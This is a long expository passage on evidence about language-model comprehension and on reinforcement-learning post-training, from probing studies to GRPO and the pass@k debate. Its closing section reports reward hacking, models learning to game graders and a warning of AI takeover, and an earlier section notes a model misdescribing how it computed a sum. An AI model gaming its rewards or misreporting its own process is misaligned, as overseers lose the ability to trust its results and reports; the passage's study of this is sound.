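Replacing the vectors therefore changed the output in the predicted direction. BART and T5 read the whole text in both directions before they write, so the opening description of a beaker could carry information about its later state. GPT-style models would have to store such information at a later word.

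The experiment cannot distinguish a vector that means "this beaker is empty" from one that means "finished with this beaker", because every test involved emptying a beaker. The first meaning is more plausible because the probe could also read colours and amounts. Li, Nye and Andreas also pointed out that their situations had only a handful of objects, far fewer than the coconut catapult in the octopus argument would involve.

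### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose the board game Othello, a small world that changes constantly. A player places a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own, and the discs in between then change colour. A single move can flip several lines, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to tell its current colour.

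The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of squares, such as "E3 D3 C5", without the rules or any description of a board, and learned to predict the next one. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

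They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's vectors. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, hardly better than on an untrained network. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about only 1.7%, compared with around 26% on an untrained network.

The researchers adjusted the network's vectors in small steps until the probe's output showed that one chosen disc had changed colour. They repeated this at several layers, because the next layer tended to undo a single change. The network's list of legal moves then contained an average of 0.12 mistakes for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. On another 1,000 boards that legal play can never produce, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The impossible boards are the better test, because the network cannot have learned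 their legal moves from its training games.

The failure of the linear probes left some doubt, because a flexible enough probe might construct a board that the network does not represent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, largely removed that doubt. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that these probes were almost perfectly accurate.

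Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when s × t = +1. If the network stores s and t separately, a linear probe can read s directly but cannot multiply it by t to get the colour. The network had to predict moves for both sides, so "mine" and "yours" were more useful than fixed colours.

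In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They found similar internal representations of the board in all seven, so the result does not depend on one network design.

Othello still suits this kind of learning much better than ordinary text does. Every legal move depends on the state of the board, so representing the board improves every prediction, whereas far fewer predictions in ordinary text depend on the situation described. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce a model of the world behind them, but it reveals little about how detailed such models are in a network trained on the web.

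### Maps of space and time

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of the real world in networks trained on real text. They gave the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from its internal vectors. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. They obtained similar results for the dates of historical figures, films, books and news headlines, and the probes were generally more accurate on larger models.

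Part of this accuracy may come from the probe. If the vector for "Lyon" only indicates that Lyon is in France, a probe can learn roughly where France is from other French cities and estimate Lyon's coordinates from that. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries while training the probe, its accuracy on those countries fell considerably, though it remained better than chance. So the model encoded some information about where places lie relative to each other, but less exactly than the 91% suggests.

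A map of this kind is also background knowledge from training. It helps a reader understand a story set in Lyon, but to keep track of a beaker or a key, the model has to work out the object's state from a text it has never seen.

### Tracing an answer inside Claude

Larger models are also harder to study because a single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated things. Anthropic has dealt with this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each of the model's vectors as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts.

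Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known example, from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Some researchers doubt that these autoencoders reliably find the features a model actually uses, since they can produce seemingly meaningful features even from networks with random weights. Interventions like this one are therefore better evidence than a list of features with plausible names.

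In March 2025 Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another from the prompt to the answer. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt never mentioned Texas, so the model must have supplied that step itself. But the researchers also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which a model could learn because the two names often occur together.

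Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model answered with words for "cold". The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Such sharing is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only learns which words follow which, because the French and Chinese sentences have almost no words in common.

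The method traces a simplified copy of the model, so it leaves part of the real computation unexplained. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successful cases, so they show what the model can do but not how it usually works.

### Correct explanations and wrong answers

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. In "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025), they gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not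 rhyme.

On a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than guessing, models that had defined a concept correctly averaged 0.55 when recognising examples of it, 0.40 when producing them and 0.40 when editing them. People who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so a definition is good evidence that a person understands the concept, but much weaker evidence that a model does, since the model was trained on many definitions.

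In "Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning", Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2024) put 40 simpler questions to seven models and 400 people. For example, after the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", they asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The models as a group performed at about chance and often changed their answers when asked again, while people did considerably better.

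The seven models' results varied widely around the group average. GPT-4 did much better than most of the others, which included Falcon and Llama 2. Critics have also objected to testing models by asking them questions. In an earlier study, Dentella's team asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found many errors. Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that study by comparing the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. By this measure, the models agreed well with people. A wrong answer may therefore mean that a model has learned the grammar but can't report it. This objection is weaker for comprehension questions, since answering questions is the ability that users care about.

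Early models in particular had trouble with negation. Ettinger found that BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" both after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a". People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so even a good predictor of text might not rank "tree" higher, and the result doesn't clearly show a failure to understand "not". Joel Jang and colleagues (2022) tested this more clearly by asking models for the wrong answer to a question instead of the right one. Models up to the size of GPT-3 did badly, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they were better at finding the right answer and gave it anyway.

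There is less evidence for newer models. In *Does Language Model Understand Language?*, Acharjee, Aich and Ali (2025) had five systems, including Llama 4 Scout, rate how similar in meaning two sentences were. Some pairs differed by a negation and others by tense or voice. The most balanced system's ratings correlated at 0.83 with human ratings in English. These overall scores combine all the sentence types, so they do not show how much of the disagreement came from negation.

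Tests of false beliefs, like the question of where Anna will look for her key, have produced a similar mixture of success and failure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review several of them in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In one study, GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-old children do. The 40 tasks were newly written so that the model would not be tested on examples from its training data. However, when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in a standard story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would expect chocolate. In a later study, many such errors disappeared when researchers added that the character could see the popcorn. Those errors probably came from missing knowledge about transparent bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

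Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models. The newer models probably answer most of the published questions correctly, partly because the questions and answers are now on the web. The studies of 2024 and 2025 cannot show whether the leading models of late 2026 still make the same kinds of mistakes on new questions.

### Good mechanisms beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz offer an explanation of how a model can represent a board or work out an intermediate step, yet fail at a simple rhyme. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of it.

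- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps them up to date, as the Othello network does with its board.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For instance, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all new sums right. The researchers found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by rotation. Its score for a possible answer c was roughly a sum of terms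 of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, while for wrong answers some of the terms are lower. This is the kind of change from stored examples to a general procedure that Gwern had imagined for GPT-3. It happened only when training also penalised large weights, and the network had nothing but sums to learn.

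Large models usually don't replace their shortcuts so neatly. Beckmann and Queloz say these models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time and contribute to the same answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism that estimates the sum and others that determine its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Like the models in Mancoridis's study, it learned to explain a method separately from learning to do the task.

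Even the Othello network mixes methods. Besides its representation of the board, it uses neurons that track how far the game has progressed and rules that apply only to certain squares. Nanda's team found that it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, when few moves remain and simpler rules are enough.

A model can also contain a sound mechanism and still be misled by a shortcut. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. BERT also used a shortcut on HANS, but in this case researchers found the better mechanism in the same network.

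One experiment partly separated general mechanisms from memorised text. Merullo and colleagues (2025) identified the weights that matter to a model's predictions across many different inputs and removed the others. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a document in the prompt. This is some evidence of comprehension, since answering from a supplied document seems to depend more on general mechanisms than on memorised text.

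Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good answers alone do not show whether a model relied on a general principle or on many shallow rules, so they think users should trust the model less than a person who gives the same answers. People also use shortcuts, but they can often notice and override them. Searle would have rejected Beckmann and Queloz's definition of understanding, but their advice about trust does not depend on that definition.

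### What came from pretraining

Several of these experiments used models trained only for prediction, so later training cannot explain the results. Hewitt and Manning left BERT's pretrained weights unchanged, as did Tenney and colleagues. Gurnee and Tegmark used base models, and the Othello network learned only to predict moves.

Li, Nye and Andreas compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. In the adventure game, their probe correctly read the state of 96.9% of objects from a T5 model that had gone through both, and 94.3% from one that had only been pretrained. Networks trained only on the game texts reached at most 81.2%, about the same as always guessing an object's most common final state. So most of the ability to keep track of objects came from pretraining on ordinary text.

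The evidence from Claude is less clear, because Anthropic studied the models after further training, not just pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a general feature for harmful requests, which seems to have formed during fine-tuning by combining features for particular kinds of harm that the model had learned in pretraining. If this is typical, later training mostly connects existing concepts to new behaviour.

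It is harder to tell which stage of training caused the failures. BERT had trouble with "not" after pretraining alone. Mancoridis tested chat models that companies had fine-tuned to give helpful explanations, which may have improved their definitions more than their ability to apply them. Testing base models on the same questions would help separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, but a base model may also fail because it continues the question instead of answering it.

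## The return of reinforcement learning on top of language models (2024 to 2026)

Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models to make them answer as people wanted, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. From 2024, they used it on a much larger scale to teach the models to solve problems.

### Training on human preferences

InstructGPT set the pattern for the early work. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe, OpenAI trained it in three steps:

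1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO, the algorithm from the Dota project, made high-scoring answers more likely.

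Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. When the answer was supposed to come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, so it must have learned those languages mainly in pretraining.

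A reward model can only predict what people will like, and people sometimes like wrong answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a program to check the answer instead.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The accuracy of o1 rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason.

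OpenAI published few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no human examples of reasoning in between. R1-Zero received rewards for correct final answers to mathematics problems, for programs that passed a set of tests, and for marking clearly where its reasoning ended and its answer began.

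By December 2025, Karpathy was calling this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### One training step

Each step of R1-Zero's training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in total.
2. A program gave each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm compared each answer with the other answers to the same question by computing its advantage, A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
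4. Training raised the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowered it for answers with a negative one. As in PPO, the algorithm limited how far one update could move these probabilities.

This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO usually needs a second network to estimate how well an answer should turn out, but GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

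Suppose 1 of the 16 answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Now suppose that a pretrained model solves problems of a certain kind 1 time in 20. It gets a reward about once every 20 tries, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is

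1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

About 18 of the 32 questions in each step would then teach it something. As it improves, it also finds rewards more often.

A network with random weights would almost never earn a first reward, which is why the web agents in OpenAI's Universe had failed. Pretraining makes early successes common enough for the model to learn from them.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's.

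R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, because it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one solution it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek had rewarded correct answers and the required format, but had never taught the model to reconsider. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning.

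The rewards used to train R1-Zero carried little information. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, and learning whether an answer is correct provides at most 1 bit. At a loss of 4 bits per token, 5.3 million bits is the information in about 1.3 million tokens of text, or roughly ten novels. The rewards could not have conveyed much mathematics, so they must mostly have determined which of its own attempts the model learned to repeat. This fits LeCun's picture of reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake. But selecting among attempts can lead to new skills, as it did for AlphaZero, which started with little more than the rules of a game.

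### Did the training add new abilities?

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether this training taught models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best case that it mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem only 1 time in 100 still has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so pass@256 reveals abilities that a single try would usually miss.

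They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available base model, on competition mathematics and tested it on other problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On the AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

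A model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes be right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test.

Some researchers think pretraining both helps and limits reinforcement learning, because it makes the first rewards reachable but leads the model to explore mostly the kinds of solution it already tends to write. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its single-try score rose by 2.1 points, while its score with 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall is small, equal to one problem on an exam the size of the AIME.

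Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 tries at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help because no answer earned a reward.

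Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test case its program passed. After this warm-up, they rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then suddenly improved until it solved nearly all of them. This refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its starting version could do. However, the result covers only one family of puzzles, and someone had to design the partial credit. The model also had to understand the instructions and know what a program is before it could earn any credit.

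In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model that produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time did not learn it when rewarded only for complete success. With partial credit for intermediate progress, the rate rose to nearly 50%.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) largely reconciled the two sides by controlling everything its models learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems the models could solve in 128 tries, though it made them more likely to succeed on a single try. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised the share of harder problems they could solve in 128 tries by up to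 42 points. Training on much harder problems did not have this effect.

Pretraining also had to include a little of the relevant material. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if at least 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if only 0.1% did. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar requirement for chains of calculations. Models trained on examples of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts, while models that could do the separate calculations but had no examples of chains did not improve.

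Yue and colleagues were probably right about the mathematics and programming they tested, which pretraining covers well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced real gains on problems just beyond what pretraining had taught. Even where it adds no new ability, it can make a large practical difference, because a user with 256 different answers often cannot tell which one is right.

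### Tasks with many steps

The evidence of new abilities is stronger for agents that work through a task in many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to do more than its starting model could. On average, the better of the agent's two attempts at a task scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked for the source of such gains. They put models with and without the training in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% of the time in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. But it was better at recovering from errors. After the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake, these figures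 rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

Recovering from mistakes can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of steps and can't repair any of them, and a single unrepaired mistake makes the task fail, it completes a 30-step task only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. Recovery takes extra steps, however, and Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they tightly limited the number of turns.

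### The case that text was a detour

Some researchers think that AI should not have been built on human text, or should at least move beyond it now. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that language models gained a generality that game-playing agents never had. But they think AI gave up the ability to discover knowledge for itself, the way AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go.

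Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits its errors. A model trained on writing from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on writing from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn continuously from the effects of their actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

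One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, so most of its training data came from its own experience, as they recommend. The essay also leaves room for language models as a starting point, since it describes today's technology as a sufficient foundation.

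Sutton went further in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, it also has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. He concluded that it can't provide useful prior knowledge for later learning, because prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth.

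Patel objected that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reward. Sutton answered with the "bitter lesson", his 2019 argument that methods that make good use of growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He said researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but in practice they become attached to it and fall behind.

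Sutton's claim about truth seems wrong for R1-Zero. The model's rewards defined which answers were right, and its pretraining supplied good initial guesses. Sutton treated mathematics as an exception, because a system can aim to find a proof and calculate the consequences of each step. His argument is therefore mainly about the physical world, where an agent has to learn what its actions will do.

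In 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Their main objection to language models, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that a model's weights stay fixed after release, however many conversations it has. They think the world is too large for any system to learn in advance, so an agent must keep adapting to whatever part it encounters.

Training a network continually on new experience tends to erase what it learned before. Oak Lab hopes to avoid this by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change. It also plans to keep adding units with random weights, which preserve the network's ability to learn. Javed said he did not object to pretraining itself. Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson, because internet text let them use enormous amounts of computation, but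 that text will eventually run out. The founders want to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed said was impossible with current technology.

LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but he wants to replace them with systems that learn mostly by predicting video and other sensory data, rather than by reinforcement learning from scratch. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds such systems. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. The comparison is rough, since one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while text is already a condensed form of what people know. But it is a good reason to doubt that text contains everything a child learns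 by looking.

### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy responded to Sutton in his own interview with Patel a month later. He thought Sutton wanted to build something like an animal, and pointed out that animals do not start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already built much of the skill into its brain. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy called this pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach the point where reinforcement learning can work. He compared the resulting models to ghosts, since they are purely digital and imitate people.

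Patel objected that evolution mostly gives animals a way to learn, while pretraining gives a model knowledge. The human genome is far too small to store the strength of every connection in the brain. Karpathy replied that a model learns facts during pretraining but also develops general methods, including the ability to learn from its prompt. He thought the facts might even hold models back, and wanted to find a way to remove many of them while keeping what he called the "cognitive core".

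This is a good answer to the claim that natural intelligence learns everything from experience, but it does not show that text is the best substitute for evolution. The Decoder reported that Karpathy also considers the reward functions in current reinforcement learning unreliable and easy to game, although he expects their use to grow. He hopes to train language models in a large and varied set of interactive environments. OpenAI had a similar aim for Universe in 2016, but it did not yet have a language model to train there.

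### The evidence of late 2026

Language models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026). Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so writing the proof was mainly a very long formal programming task.

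Models have also solved open problems. In December 2026 an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

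Both sides can claim part of this success. These systems started with text, and no agent that learned only from its own experience has matched their range. That counts against Sutton's view that a language model is a bad place to start. But a new proof goes beyond anything in the training text, and a computer can check and reward both proofs and programs. Silver and Sutton had expected progress on such work to come from experience. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to divide the credit more precisely.

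Sutton had already treated mathematics as a separate case, so physical tasks are a better test of his position. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result is hard to explain if language models can predict only what people would say. But the robot was simulated, more than a third of the episodes failed, and current models learn from images as well as text. LeCun could reasonably say that a system trained mainly on video would do better, though the test did not include one.

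None of these results answers Oak Lab's main objection. An agent can keep notes and learn from its prompt during a task, but its weights normally do not change as it works. These methods were evidently enough for an 11-day project, but a job that someone learns over several years would be a harder test.

### The return of an older worry

Reinforcement learning also brought back reward hacking, a problem that language models had seemed to reduce. A language model can understand a request for a clean kitchen, but if its training rewards only the number of plates washed, it can still learn to dirty clean plates and wash them again.

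Developers encountered this problem early. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in large-scale training can learn to exploit their mistakes. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because using them for longer could lead to the same kind of cheating. OpenAI also observed such cheating when it tested o1.

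Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences and co-authored the InstructGPT study, said in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..." (Forbes Australia, November 2026) describes the concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Comprehension could make this worse, because a model that understands how its graders think can fool them more easily.

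Checking the reasoning as well as the answer may help. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced cheating and made the reasoning more accurate. They knew every correct step because they had generated the problems themselves, but nobody knows every correct step for an open research question.
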